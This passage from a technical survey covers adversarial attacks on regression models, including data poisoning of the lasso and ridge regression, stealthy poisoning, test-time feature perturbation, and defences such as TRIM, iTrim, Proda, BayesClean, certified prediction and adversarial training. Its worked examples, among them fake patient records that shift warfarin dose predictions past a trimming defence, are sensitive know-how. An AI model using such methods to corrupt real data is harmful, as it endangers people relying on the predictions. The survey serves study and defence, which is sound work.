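Maurya and Honorio (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression*, asked how much data the lasso needs to find the true support when an attacker has perturbed every row of the feature matrix. Their attacker is weaker than Li and colleagues' in one respect. The perturbation of a row may depend only on that row, so the attacker cannot exploit chance correlations in the whole sample.

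They find that perturbing irrelevant features also helps the attacker, even though the responses do not depend on those features. The perturbation makes their values more variable, which produces larger accidental correlations with the relevant features, so the lasso needs more data to tell them apart. For relevant features, the attacker does best to perturb along the true coefficient vector w. If the analyst sees x + e instead of x, the response equals the prediction from the altered features minus eᵀw (plus the usual noise), so eᵀw acts as extra noise in the response. For a given length of e, that extra noise is largest when e is parallel to w.

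Without an attacker, the required sample size grows as k log p, where k is the number of relevant features and p is the total number of features. Under attack, Maurya and Honorio's guarantee requires a sample size that grows as k² log p, or as k log p if the perturbations are Gaussian. With ten relevant features, the general guarantee needs about ten times as many points, ignoring constants. The theorem proves that these sample sizes are sufficient but not that they are necessary, so an attacker may not be able to force the full increase.

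If the perturbations are uncorrelated with the observed features, the penalty needed to keep irrelevant features out shrinks as the sample grows (in the scaling that averages the loss), and the lasso eventually finds even small true coefficients. If they are correlated, the guarantee requires a penalty above a fixed level at any sample size, so the lasso may drop relevant features with small coefficients however much data is collected. A tester should therefore look for errors in the features that depend on the features themselves, such as a sensor that reads too high on large values.

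Two papers from 2026 study people who influence a regression without breaking into a database. In *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, the manipulator is the analyst, who leaves the original data unchanged but searches a large pool of extra variables for one that reverses the signs of chosen coefficients when added to the model. The analyst can often find one that also makes the reversed coefficients statistically significant. According to the paper, selection consistency, the guarantee that a method finds the right variables as the sample grows, gives little protection in a finite sample. Leaving out a variable can also reverse signs, so readers of a regression study need to know which variables the analyst tried and dropped.

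*Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) considers manipulation of the feature values themselves, such as when health-care providers record diagnoses more intensively because a formula rewards them for it. Choosing a subset of features without penalizing coefficient size becomes unstable once such manipulation is more than trivial.

Other recent work attacks models other than the lasso. *A Speculative GLRT-Backed Approach for Robust Deep Learning-Based Array Processing* (2025) perturbs the signals that reach neural networks used for direction finding, under ℓ₂ and ℓ_∞ budgets. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) balance damage against the risk of detection. Li and colleagues' objective addresses that risk only by keeping some coefficients unchanged. But Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attack ridge regression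 and neural networks and measure prediction error, so their results do not show how stealthy an attack on feature selection could be.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) replaces gradient steps with global optimisation, which can prove that no better attack exists. For the lasso, the distance formulas give the provably smallest change to the responses that alters which features are selected. They do not cover arbitrary changes to the feature matrix, for which Li and colleagues' descent method gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

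## Poisoning that raises prediction error, and trimming as a defence

An attacker who only wants a model to predict badly has more freedom than one who wants a particular feature selected, because many different wrong fits predict badly. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues built a general attack of this kind on linear regression. They also proposed a defence called TRIM, which later papers have mostly tried to improve or evade.

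### Choosing the poisoned points

Jagielski and colleagues scale every feature and response to lie between 0 and 1 and let the attacker add points anywhere in that range. The attacker chooses these points to maximise the model's error on clean data after the owner fits the model to the clean and poisoned points together. They approximately solve this bi-level problem with the gradient ascent method that Xiao and colleagues used against the lasso. The method moves one poisoned point at a time and refits the model after each move.

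Xiao and colleagues kept each poisoned point's response fixed. Letting it move as well takes only one more derivative. In least squares without an intercept, raising the response y_c of a poisoned point with features x_c changes the coefficients at the rate (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹x_c, where X̂ includes the poisoned rows. Suppose the attacker measures damage by how far the predictions move from those of the clean fit β₀. For a single poisoned point, the damage then grows with y_c at a rate proportional to

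x_cᵀβ − x_cᵀβ₀,

the difference between the poisoned and the clean prediction at that point. Once the point has pulled the fit upwards at its own position, the gradient raises its response further, until it reaches the limit of 1. Effective poisoned points therefore tend to lie at the edges of the permitted range.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, so the starting points matter. The researchers copy random training points and either replace each response y with 1 − y or round 1 − y to 0 or 1. A house with a scaled price of 0.3 starts at 0.7 under the first rule and at 1 under the second. They were surprised that the choice of starting features made little difference. The attacker also chooses whether to measure the error on the clean training data (with the model's penalty included) or on a separate validation set.

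A second attack, StatP, skips the optimisation. It draws points from a normal distribution with the training data's mean and covariance and rounds each feature to 0 or 1. It then queries the model at each point and sets the response to the end of the range farther from the prediction. The attacker needs only rough statistics of the training data and the ability to query the model. On the house data, StatP took about a tenth of a second, while the gradient attack took 408 seconds against the lasso.

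### Doses, loans and house prices

The researchers used records of warfarin doses (167 features after preprocessing), loan interest rates (89) and house prices (275). From each data set they took 1,400 records and used a third for training. The poisoned points made up between 4 and 20 per cent of the training table. Against the lasso on the house data, the attacker's choices had these effects at 20 per cent:

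| Starting response | What the attack adjusts | Where it measures error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | Features | Training data | 0.054 |
| 1 − y | Features and response | Training data | 0.052 |
| Rounded | Features | Training data | 0.172 |
| Rounded | Features and response | Training data | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Features and response | Validation data | 0.369 |

The first row shows the older attack, adapted to regression. Adjusting the response made no real difference when the attacker measured error on the training data. The last attack, which used validation data, was 6.83 times as damaging as the first, and 12 per cent poisoning was enough for it to raise the mean squared error to 0.369. A model with that error predicts less accurately than one that always predicts 0.5, which has a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

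Across all the data sets, the largest increase in prediction error over a clean model was 155.7-fold. Poisoning had much less effect on the loan data, where five similar attacks on the lasso produced errors between 0.027 and 0.038 at 20 per cent poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan data do not follow a line closely even when clean, so poisoned points cannot lie as far from the rest.

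For warfarin, 20 per cent poisoning changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139 per cent under the lasso and 151 per cent under ridge regression. Under the lasso, one patient in ten had their predicted dose change by at least 359 per cent. With 8 per cent poisoning, predicted doses still changed by about 75 per cent or more for half of the patients. A clinic that compared a few predictions with known doses would notice changes this large.

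These attacks did not require the real training data. When the attacker computed the poison from a substitute data set, the error was between 0.89 and 1.30 times that of the original attack in ten of twelve comparisons. The two exceptions were gradient attacks on the house data, with ratios of 0.48 for ridge and 1.78 for the lasso. A ratio above 1 is possible because gradient ascent on the real data is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

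### Fit, discard, refit

Suppose a table holds N points, of which n are genuine. TRIM fits the model to n points chosen at random and computes the residuals of all N. It keeps the n points with the smallest squared residuals, refits the model to those, and repeats until the loss stops falling. This is the trimmed fit from robust statistics mentioned in the first section, with n as the number of points kept.

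Suppose four genuine points lie close to the line y = x, one poisoned point lies at (4, 0), and the model is a line through the origin. TRIM has to keep four of the five points, and its random start leaves out the third genuine point.

| Point | Feature | Response | Residual, first fit (slope 0.56) | Residual, second fit (slope 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.68 | −0.21 |
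| 3 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.41 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.75 | −0.01 |
| Poisoned | 4 | 0 | −2.25 | −4.01 |

The poisoned point has the largest residual after the first fit, so TRIM drops it and restores the third point. The slope returns to 1.00, compared with 0.65 for a fit to all five points. In the next round the same four points have the smallest residuals, so TRIM stops.

Jagielski and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops. Switching to the n points with the smallest residuals under the current fit cannot raise the loss, and neither can refitting to those points. Since there are only finitely many sets of n points, the loss must eventually stop falling. In their experiments, the procedure stopped within a few dozen rounds.

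However, TRIM may stop at the wrong fit. If the random start leaves out point 4 instead, the first slope is 0.47. Point 4 then has a residual of 2.12 and the poisoned point has a residual of −1.88, so TRIM leaves out point 4 again and keeps the poisoned point. The other four possible starts all lead to the right fit. The sum of squared residuals is 7.7 for the wrong fit and 0.09 for the right one, so running TRIM from several random starts and keeping the fit with the lowest loss would avoid this error.

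Against the gradient attack, TRIM kept the error no more than 1 per cent above the clean model's in every ridge and lasso experiment, and 6.4 per cent below it on the house data with the lasso. Older methods did much worse. With ridge regression on the house data, RANSAC, which fits random subsets and looks for one with few outliers, left the error at 4.66 times the clean model's. Huber regression gave an error there 3.28 times that of a model with no defence. However, the attacker in these tests had not designed the poison to get past TRIM.

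### When the false records agree better than the true ones

The theorem on damage concerns the best possible set of n points, which TRIM may fail to find. Let α be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of genuine ones, and let L be the clean model's loss on the genuine data, including any penalty. Then there are at least (1 − α)n genuine points on which the trimmed model's mean squared error is at most

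L / (1 − α).

The proof starts from the fact that the n genuine points are one of the sets TRIM could choose, so the best set has a loss of at most L. At most αn points in that set are poisoned, so at least (1 − α)n are genuine, and their squared errors cannot add up to more than the total for the set. Averaging over only the genuine points, instead of all n, gives the factor 1/(1 − α). If 20 per cent of the table is poisoned, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

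The theorem holds however the attacker chose the poison, but it leaves out up to αn genuine points, on which the error can be very large. Suppose a clinic has eight patients on a blood thinner. Six lack a gene variant and need 28, 28, 30, 30, 32 and 32 mg a week. The two with the variant need 18 and 22 mg. A regression on the variant predicts 30 mg for the first group and 20 mg for the second. An attacker adds two fake patients with the variant and a dose of 30 mg each.

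TRIM has to keep eight of the ten records. The squared residuals of the eight genuine records add up to 24. If TRIM drops the two genuine patients with the variant and keeps the two false ones, the total is only 16, because the false doses are identical and the genuine doses they replace differ. The best trimmed fit therefore predicts 30 mg for everybody, which is 50 per cent too much for patients with the variant. More random starts would not help, because this is the global optimum.

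The theorem still holds. The mean squared error is 2.7 on the six patients without the variant, below the limit of 4, and 104 on the two patients with the variant. One false record would not have been enough, because dropping it would have given the lowest loss. A small group is exposed when the attacker can add about as many records as the group has members. A tester should therefore check which records TRIM removes as well as how many.

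### Estimating how much is poisoned

TRIM requires the number of points to remove as an input. Müller and colleagues object that Jagielski and colleagues supplied the true number in their tests, which no defender would have. If the estimate is too low, poisoned points stay in the table, and if it is too high, TRIM removes genuine points and the error on new data rises again. Cross-validation on the poisoned table cannot determine the right number.

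Their solution, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of assumed poisoning rates and records each training loss. The loss should drop steeply while TRIM is removing poisoned points and then level off. iTrim picks the first rate at which the loss differs from the loss at the previous rate by less than a threshold, set at 0.001 for data scaled to between 0 and 1. Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.05 worked about equally well on their 26 data sets. In the five-point example, the mean squared residual is 2.12 with nothing removed, 0.022 with one point removed and 0.013 with two, so the curve bends at one, which is the true number of poisoned points.

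In the clinic example, the mean squared residual falls from 12.4 to 6.5 when TRIM removes one record and to 2.0 when it removes two. A third removal lowers it only to 1.6. From this bend at two removals, the defender would correctly conclude that two records are false, but would then delete the records of the two genuine patients with the variant.

Müller and colleagues tested iTrim against a new attack called Flip, which needs only a substitute data set and the range of believable responses. Flip selects the records whose responses can move furthest, leaves their features unchanged and sets each response to the opposite end of the range. With 4 per cent poisoning, the mean squared error of most models doubled on average. On the warfarin data, 2 per cent poisoning raised the lasso's mean absolute error from 8.49 to 11.20, and iTrim brought it back to 8.49.

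Flip barely affected Huber regression, which had failed badly against the gradient attack. Without any other defence, Huber regression's error on the warfarin data rose from 8.40 to 8.46. This is probably because the Huber loss limits the influence of large residuals but not of extreme features. Flip leaves the features unchanged, while the gradient attack can push them to the edge of their range. A robust loss that does well against one of these attacks may therefore do badly against the other. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) also concludes that robust regression cannot withstand targeted attacks on high-dimensional data.

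The same experiments covered nonlinear models, which earlier work on poisoned regression had left out. StatP had little effect on a neural network, whose error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055 with 10 per cent poisoning. StatP puts its points in corners of the feature space where genuine data are rare, so a flexible model can fit both those points and the genuine ones, while a linear model has to compromise between them. Flip worked on neural networks and kernel ridge regression because no smooth curve can fit both its false responses and the genuine records with similar features.

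### A stronger attack, and many small fits

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack, Nopt, that maximises the loss on the whole training set, including the poisoned points already in it, whereas the earlier gradient attack maximised the loss on clean data only. The paper also reports results for least squares and the elastic net, while Jagielski and colleagues show only ridge and the lasso. The table gives the mean squared error at 20 per cent poisoning, first for the earlier attack and then for Nopt.

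| Data | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.055, 0.070 | 0.070, 0.100 | 0.085, 0.100 | 0.040, 0.080 |
| Loans | 0.061, 0.081 | 0.043, 0.095 | 0.062, 0.094 | 0.032, 0.091 |
| Warfarin | 0.077, 0.100 | 0.134, 0.145 | 0.110, 0.140 | 0.031, 0.110 |

Nopt produces the larger error in every cell, and on a fourth data set, about bicycle hire, its error is three to four times as large. But these numbers may not be reliable. Wen and colleagues attribute Nopt's advantage to its effect on the model's training error. If that error includes the poisoned points, the comparison favours Nopt, because a point with an absurd response adds to the training error even where it hardly moves the line. The paper also prints the same three columns twice, once as least-squares, ridge and lasso errors and once as lasso errors at 4, 12 and 20 per cent poisoning, so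 one set of labels must be wrong.

Their defence, Proda, draws many small random groups of points and fits a line to each. For each line, it refits using the n points in the table closest to that line, then keeps the fit with the smallest error overall. It works if at least one group contains no poison. If 20 per cent of the table is poisoned, a group of γ points is clean with probability 0.8^γ. To keep the chance of drawing no clean group below 1 in 100,000, Proda needs 38 groups of 6 points, about 5,900 groups of 28, or about 807,000 groups of 50.

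Each group must contain at least one more point than there are features, which makes Proda impractical for data with many features. For the 275 features of the house data, it would need more than 10²⁷ groups. Wen and colleagues cut the data to between three and eight features for their tests. They stress that TRIM could in theory take exponentially many rounds, while Proda's running time has a fixed limit. In their comparison, however, TRIM was faster on average, at about 0.02 seconds.

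Proda also needs an assumed poisoning rate, and the recommended setting is the highest realistic one. On the warfarin data with 20 per cent poisoning, the error was 0.104 when the assumed rate was 10 per cent and 0.003 when it was 20 per cent, compared with 0.036 for the clean data. The 0.003 is probably so low because the error was measured only on the points that the defence kept, which by design lie close to the line. It does not show that the model would predict new doses better.

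### Poison that stays close to the line

An attacker who doesn't care about detection should use every point available. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) proves this for a relaxed version of one special case, a line that predicts the rank of each key in a sorted list. To stay hidden, the attacker has to do less damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2026) model this trade-off with an attacker who maximises a weighted difference between the model's error and the risk of detection.

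Their measure of risk is lowest for points about one standard deviation above or below the clean fit, where many genuine points also lie. Each such point does limited harm. If 20 per cent of the table consisted of points one standard deviation above the clean fit, with the same spread of features as the genuine data, they would raise every prediction by 0.2 standard deviations and the mean squared error by only 4 per cent. The attacker gains more by putting the points where they have leverage, or by adding more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider large shares of poison realistic when the data come from sensors, because many devices of the same make have the same security flaw.

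The attack was tested on data about loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use. The attacker knew the training data but not the defence. Against the stealthiest version, most of the defences tested (TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which looks for points with unusual gradients) gave a larger test error than no defence. TRIM removes a fixed number of points, so if it cannot find the poisoned ones, it removes genuine ones and the poisoned share of the data rises.

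TRIM also failed at high poisoning rates. In an artificial example, it began to miss poisoned points at about 24 per cent poisoning, even though it was given the correct number of points to remove. The researchers believe that this much poison pulls the fit so far towards the poisoned points that the genuine points have larger residuals.

Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need the poisoning rate as an input. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance, and rejects points whose responses lie too many standard deviations from the prediction. It did better than most other defences when more than 20 to 30 per cent of the data was poisoned, and about as well as the others at low rates. DUTI, which uses a small set of trusted records to find harmful ones, also did well except on the Boston data. The tests included no attack designed to evade BayesClean,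 so its results have the same weakness as TRIM's original ones.

As of 2026, trimming is a reasonable defence against a few conspicuous poisoned points, but it can do harm if the poisoned points are numerous or hard to detect. A defender who has trusted records should use them to compare test error with and without trimming before using the trimmed model.

### Guarantees for single predictions

A defence can also come with a certificate, a proven limit on how far any attack within a budget can move a prediction. Jagielski and colleagues' theorem limits an average over most of the genuine points, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any one patient's dose. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) certifies each prediction separately, without assumptions about the data's distribution or the type of model.

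One of their methods sorts the training records into an odd number T of groups by a fixed rule that looks only at the record itself. It fits a separate model to each group and predicts the median of their outputs. Adding or deleting one record affects only one of these models. Suppose five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the user needs the prediction to stay at or below 5.4. The median is 4. An attacker who turns the 2 into a million moves the median to 5, which is still acceptable, but corrupting a second model moves it to 6. The prediction therefore withstands one changed record. In general it withstands

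R = (number of models at or below the limit) − (T + 1)/2

changed records, here 4 − 3 = 1. For a range with both a lower and an upper limit, the certificate is the smaller of the two values of R.

More groups allow a larger R, but each model then has less data to learn from. In the experiments, splitting the data into the largest number of groups lowered the best certified accuracy by up to 28 per cent. Hammoudeh and Lowd get stronger guarantees from the same data by letting the groups overlap and by refitting each model without each of its records in turn, to check whether an attacker needs to change more than one record to corrupt it. This check covers only deletions, but that is enough against an attacker who can only add records, because deleting the added records restores the original table.

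With these refinements, the method certified half of the test predictions on house prices in Ames, Iowa, to within 15 per cent of the true price when the attacker changes up to 1 per cent of the training records, or about 26 sales. On life expectancy, it certified half of the predictions to within three years, again with up to 1 per cent of the records changed. A simpler model, which predicts the median price of the most similar houses, certified 30 per cent of the Ames predictions with 4 per cent of the records changed.

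These rates are far below the 20 per cent at which researchers usually test attacks and defences. A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, because the method assumes the worst about every model that the attacker can reach. A certificate holds whether the poisoned records are conspicuous or stealthy, because the proof depends only on their number.

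## Perturbed inputs at prediction time and training against them

An attacker at test time changes the inputs to a trained model, as the house owner does by understating the distance to the station. For a linear model, a short formula gives the worst change the attacker can make. With the same formula, training against such changes becomes a penalised regression that closely resembles the lasso.

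### The worst change to one input

Let r = y − xᵀβ be the model's residual on an input x. If the attacker adds Δ to the input, the residual becomes r − Δᵀβ. The attacker therefore wants Δᵀβ to be as large as possible, with the opposite sign to r. If the limit on the change is ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, the largest value of Δᵀβ is ε times a quantity that mathematicians call the dual norm of β, written ‖β‖\*. The worst residual has size

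|r| + ε‖β‖\*.

Suppose β = (3, 0, 0, −1), the model's prediction is 0.5 too low, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. The attacker lowers the first feature by 0.1 and raises the fourth by 0.1, which lowers the prediction by another 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The residual grows from 0.5 to 0.9 and the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81. Changing the second or third feature would have no effect, because their coefficients are zero.

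The dual norm depends on how the limit measures the change. The table applies three limits of 0.1 to the same model.

| Limit on the change | Dual norm of β | Best attack | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature (ℓ_∞) | Sum of absolute coefficients (ℓ₁): 4 | Change every feature that has a non-zero coefficient by 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Length of the change (ℓ₂) | Length of β (ℓ₂): 3.16 | Change features in proportion to their coefficients | 0.67 |
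| Sum of the absolute changes (ℓ₁) | Largest absolute coefficient (ℓ_∞): 3 | Change only the first feature | 0.64 |

A model is well protected against an attacker if its coefficients are small in the dual of the norm that limits the attack, and the choice of norm matters most when there are many features. For example, a model with 100 coefficients of 0.1 and a model with a single coefficient of 1 both have coefficient vectors of Euclidean length 1, so a ridge penalty treats them alike. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 can move the first model's prediction by 1 and the second's by only 0.1. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) studies this mismatch and gives a bound on the damage that grows with the square root of the number of features.

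Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack in such a test. If each of the 100 features moves by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the prediction typically moves by about 0.1, a tenth as far as an attacker can move it.

To test a model on a whole data set, we can square the formula and average it. The worst-case mean squared error is

(mean squared error) + 2ε‖β‖\* · (mean absolute error) + ε²‖β‖\*².

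With a mean squared error of 1, a mean absolute error of 0.8, a dual norm of 4 and ε = 0.1, this gives 1 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 1.80. The tester does not need to run any attack. The norm excludes the intercept because an attacker cannot change the column of ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the same change to the input is also the worst for absolute error, the Huber loss and any other convex loss that grows with the size of the residual. The attacker needs to know whether the prediction is too high or too low, because a small push in the wrong direction makes the prediction more accurate. A house owner who only wants a higher valuation can ignore the residual and push the prediction up by ε‖β‖\*.

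### Regressors that are not linear

A neural network is nearly linear close to a given input. If it outputs one number, the gradient at that input takes the place of the coefficient vector β, and a small attack can move the output by about ε times the gradient's dual norm.

Balda and colleagues extend this approach to models with many outputs, such as a network that adds colour to grey photographs. They approximate f(x + Δ) by f(x) + JΔ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The attacker usually doesn't know the true colours, so they assume that the network's output is correct and look for the Δ that makes JΔ longest. Under an ℓ₂ limit, this Δ points in the direction that J stretches most. Under an ℓ₁ limit, the attacker puts the whole change on the input whose column in J is longest, which gives a single-pixel attack on a grey image.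 The ℓ_∞ problem is NP-hard, so they take the columns in order of length and give each change the sign that lengthens the running total.

For a colour image of 680 by 480 pixels, J would have around 8 × 10¹¹ entries, too many to store. The attacker can instead follow the gradient of the squared error, which does not require J. However, if the attacker takes the current output as correct, the squared error and its gradient are both zero. Balda and colleagues therefore start from a random nearby input and take several small steps, recomputing the gradient each time.

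A zero gradient can also mislead a tester, as it can for features that the lasso leaves out. For example, f(x) = x² has zero slope at x = 0, so a linearised attack predicts no effect there, but moving x by 0.5 changes the output by 0.25.

Balda and colleagues score an attack by comparing its output error with the error from random noise of the same size, so they need neither a class label nor a threshold. On the colouring network, taking repeated steps accounted for more than 10 decibels of the loss in output quality (10 decibels is a tenfold increase in mean squared error). Autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, were more robust. One resisted changes to a single pixel, but an attack on 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, increased its output error considerably more than random changes to 100 pixels did.

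For a linear model with a limit on the change to each feature, this comparison reduces to ‖β‖₁/‖β‖₂. The ratio is 1.26 in the four-feature example and can be as high as the square root of the number of features. A low ratio means only that an attacker does little more damage than random noise would. The model is still unsafe if random noise alone spoils its predictions.

### Worst-case fitting as a penalty

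Adversarial training fits a model to minimise its loss on the worst permitted change to each training input. For most models, this requires attacking the training data again and again during the fit. For linear regression, the dual-norm formula gives the result of every attack in advance, so the fit minimises

Σ (|y_i − x_iᵀβ| + δ‖β‖\*)².

The radius δ is the size of the change that the analyst prepares for, which may differ from the ε that an attacker uses. The problem is convex, and a penalty on the coefficients replaces the attacker.

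Earlier work on robust regression reached similar penalties by treating the feature matrix as uncertain. The analyst chooses β to minimise the largest value of ‖y − (X + Δ)β‖₂ over all permitted changes Δ to the matrix. El Ghaoui and Lebret limited the Frobenius norm of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this norm is at most ρ, the vector Δβ has length at most ρ‖β‖₂. The worst Δ gives Δβ this full length and points it opposite to the vector of residuals, now written r, so the analyst minimises ‖y − Xβ‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂. This Δ is a multiple of rβᵀ, which has rank one, so for a given β an attacker limited to rank-one changes can do as much damage as one who can make any change within the same norm limit.

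*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) limits the change to each column separately. If column i can change by a vector δ_i of length at most c_i, the residual becomes r − Σβ_iδ_i. By the triangle inequality, its length is at most ‖r‖₂ + Σc_i|β_i|. The attacker reaches this limit by moving every column along the residual, with signs chosen so that their effects add up. The worst case is therefore the unsquared error plus an ℓ₁ penalty.

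| What can change | The worst-case fit minimises |
|---|---|
| Each entry, by at most δ | Σ(\|r_i\| + δ‖β‖₁)² |
| Each row, by a length of at most δ | Σ(\|r_i\| + δ‖β‖₂)² |
| Each column, by a length of at most c | ‖r‖₂ + c‖β‖₁ |
| The whole matrix, by a Frobenius norm of at most ρ | ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖β‖₂ |

The first and third rows both contain an ℓ₁ norm but describe different attackers. Changing each of a column's n entries by δ moves the column a Euclidean distance of δ√n. An attacker who can move the column that far in any direction can do more harm by concentrating the changes on the points with the largest residuals.

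The fit in the third row is also an ordinary lasso fit. For each selected feature, its optimality conditions require x_iᵀr/‖r‖₂ = c·sign(β_i), which is the lasso condition with λ = c‖r‖₂. In the clinic's table from the first section, λ was 1 and the residual had length 1.62, so c = 0.62. The clinic's lasso fit is therefore also the best fit against someone who can then change each column, which has length 1, by a length of up to 0.62. In the worst case its residual grows to 5.3, compared with 6.4 for a model with all coefficients at zero, which no change to the features can affect.

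This lets analysts set penalties from what they know about the measurements. A feature measured by an accurate instrument gets a small c_i and so a light penalty. Xu and colleagues also allow joint limits, such as at most k corrupt features.

In these problems the analyst chooses β before the matrix changes, whereas a poisoning attack changes the matrix before the fit. The worst-case fit still gives some protection against poisoned features. If someone has altered the matrix by no more than the limit, the original matrix is among those the analyst considered when minimising the worst case, so the residual on the original features cannot exceed that worst case.

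### From an exact fit to no fit

Ribeiro and colleagues show how the adversarial fit depends on the radius. The clinic's table is small enough that we can work this out by hand for an attacker who can change each entry by up to δ. The last column gives the λ at which the ordinary lasso has the same coefficients.

| Radius δ | Age | Smoking | Zinc deficiency | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
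| 0.27 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.38 |
| 0.40 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.50 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 or more |

Up to a radius of 0.25, the coefficients don't shrink and the model reproduces all four responses exactly. A single data point with y = 1 and an input x of length 1 shows why. If β = αx, the fit minimises |1 − α| + δ|α|. When δ is below 1, the first term falls faster than the second rises as α increases from 0 to 1, so the minimum is at α = 1 and the fit is exact. Once δ passes 1, the minimum jumps to α = 0. The absolute residual has a kink at zero, which can make residuals exactly zero just as the lasso's penalty can make coefficients exactly zero.

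Ribeiro and colleagues prove the general version for data with more features than points and linearly independent rows. For every perturbation radius up to a computable threshold, adversarial training returns the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression and the lasso approach such a fit only as λ goes to zero.

If a model has no training error after adversarial training, the tester should therefore not assume that the radius has reduced overfitting.

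At the other extreme, all coefficients are zero once δ reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, with the numerator measured in the attacker's norm. For the clinic, this threshold is 6/12 = 0.5. Every entry in its table is +½ or −½, so an attacker who can change each entry by ½ can set the whole table to zero, which removes all information about the patients.

Between these extremes, the fit resembles the lasso or ridge regression. The squared objective contains the term 2δ‖β‖\* times the mean absolute residual. If that mean hardly changes with β, the term acts as an ordinary penalty on the norm. The fit matches the lasso exactly if all responses are positive, the features have mean zero and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its response, because the mean absolute residual then equals the mean response. On records of 442 diabetes patients, the coefficients from ℓ_∞ adversarial training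 and from the lasso followed almost the same paths as the penalty grew. Training against ℓ₂ changes resembled ridge regression, except that a large enough radius set every coefficient to exactly zero, which ridge never does.

### A radius that does not depend on the noise

The lasso's λ has to exceed the chance correlations between irrelevant features and the noise to keep those features out. If the measurement errors become ten times larger, λ has to be ten times larger too, and an analyst rarely knows the size of the errors in advance. In adversarial training, the penalty contains the mean absolute residual, so it grows with the noise and δ can stay the same.

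Ribeiro and colleagues make this precise for ℓ_∞ changes. Their bound on prediction error requires δ to exceed 3‖Xᵀe‖_∞/‖e‖₁, where e is the vector of noise in the responses. Rescaling e doesn't change this ratio. The corresponding condition for the lasso has only the numerator, so its threshold scales with the noise. Xu and colleagues' unsquared version, called the square-root lasso, also avoids this dependence because its effective penalty is c‖r‖₂.

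In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) use this to set a default radius. They draw many random noise vectors e, compute ‖Xᵀe‖_∞/‖e‖₁ for each and take the 95th percentile. For 100 independent standardised features, the radius is about 0.14 with 1,000 data points and 0.04 with 10,000.

The default radius shrinks as the data grow because it is meant to give good predictions on clean inputs. An attacker who can change a form by 0.2 can still do so however many records the analyst collects. To protect against that attacker, the analyst has to set the radius by what the attacker can do and not shrink it as the data grow.

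The default still helped when Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on seven data sets. They compared it with a lasso whose penalty they chose by cross-validation, and let an attacker change each test feature by up to 0.2. The adversarially trained model had the higher R² on all seven. The difference was small for diamond prices (0.64 against 0.61) and large for the ages of abalone, a shellfish (0.18 against −0.37, which is worse than always predicting the average).

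### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Shrinking coefficients to limit the attacker also moves them away from their true values. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate the cost for independent Gaussian features with standard deviation 1 and an attacker with an ℓ₂ limit. Let β₀ be the true coefficients, σ the standard deviation of the noise and s² = σ² + ‖β − β₀‖² the ordinary mean squared error on new data. The worst-case error is

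s² + ε²‖β‖² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖β‖s.

This is the average from the start of the section, since the mean absolute value of a Gaussian residual is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. They prove that the best possible compromises between the two errors all have the form β₀/(1 + γ), so the analyst should shrink every true coefficient by the same proportion. With ‖β₀‖ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formula gives:

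| Shrinkage of the true coefficients | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 10 per cent | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 48 per cent (lowest worst-case error) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 100 per cent (always predict zero) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under this attack, the true model does slightly worse than a model that does not use its inputs. The first 10 per cent of shrinkage raises the ordinary error by only 1 per cent but achieves almost two fifths of the possible reduction in the worst-case error. Achieving the rest of that reduction raises the ordinary error much more.

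Setting σ to zero in the formula shows that the true coefficients minimise both the ordinary and the worst-case error when the responses contain no noise and ε is at most √(2/π), about 0.8. Their ordinary residuals are exactly zero, and any shrinkage would add more error than it removes by weakening the attack. With any noise, some shrinkage lowers the worst-case error, so no coefficients minimise both errors, even with unlimited data.

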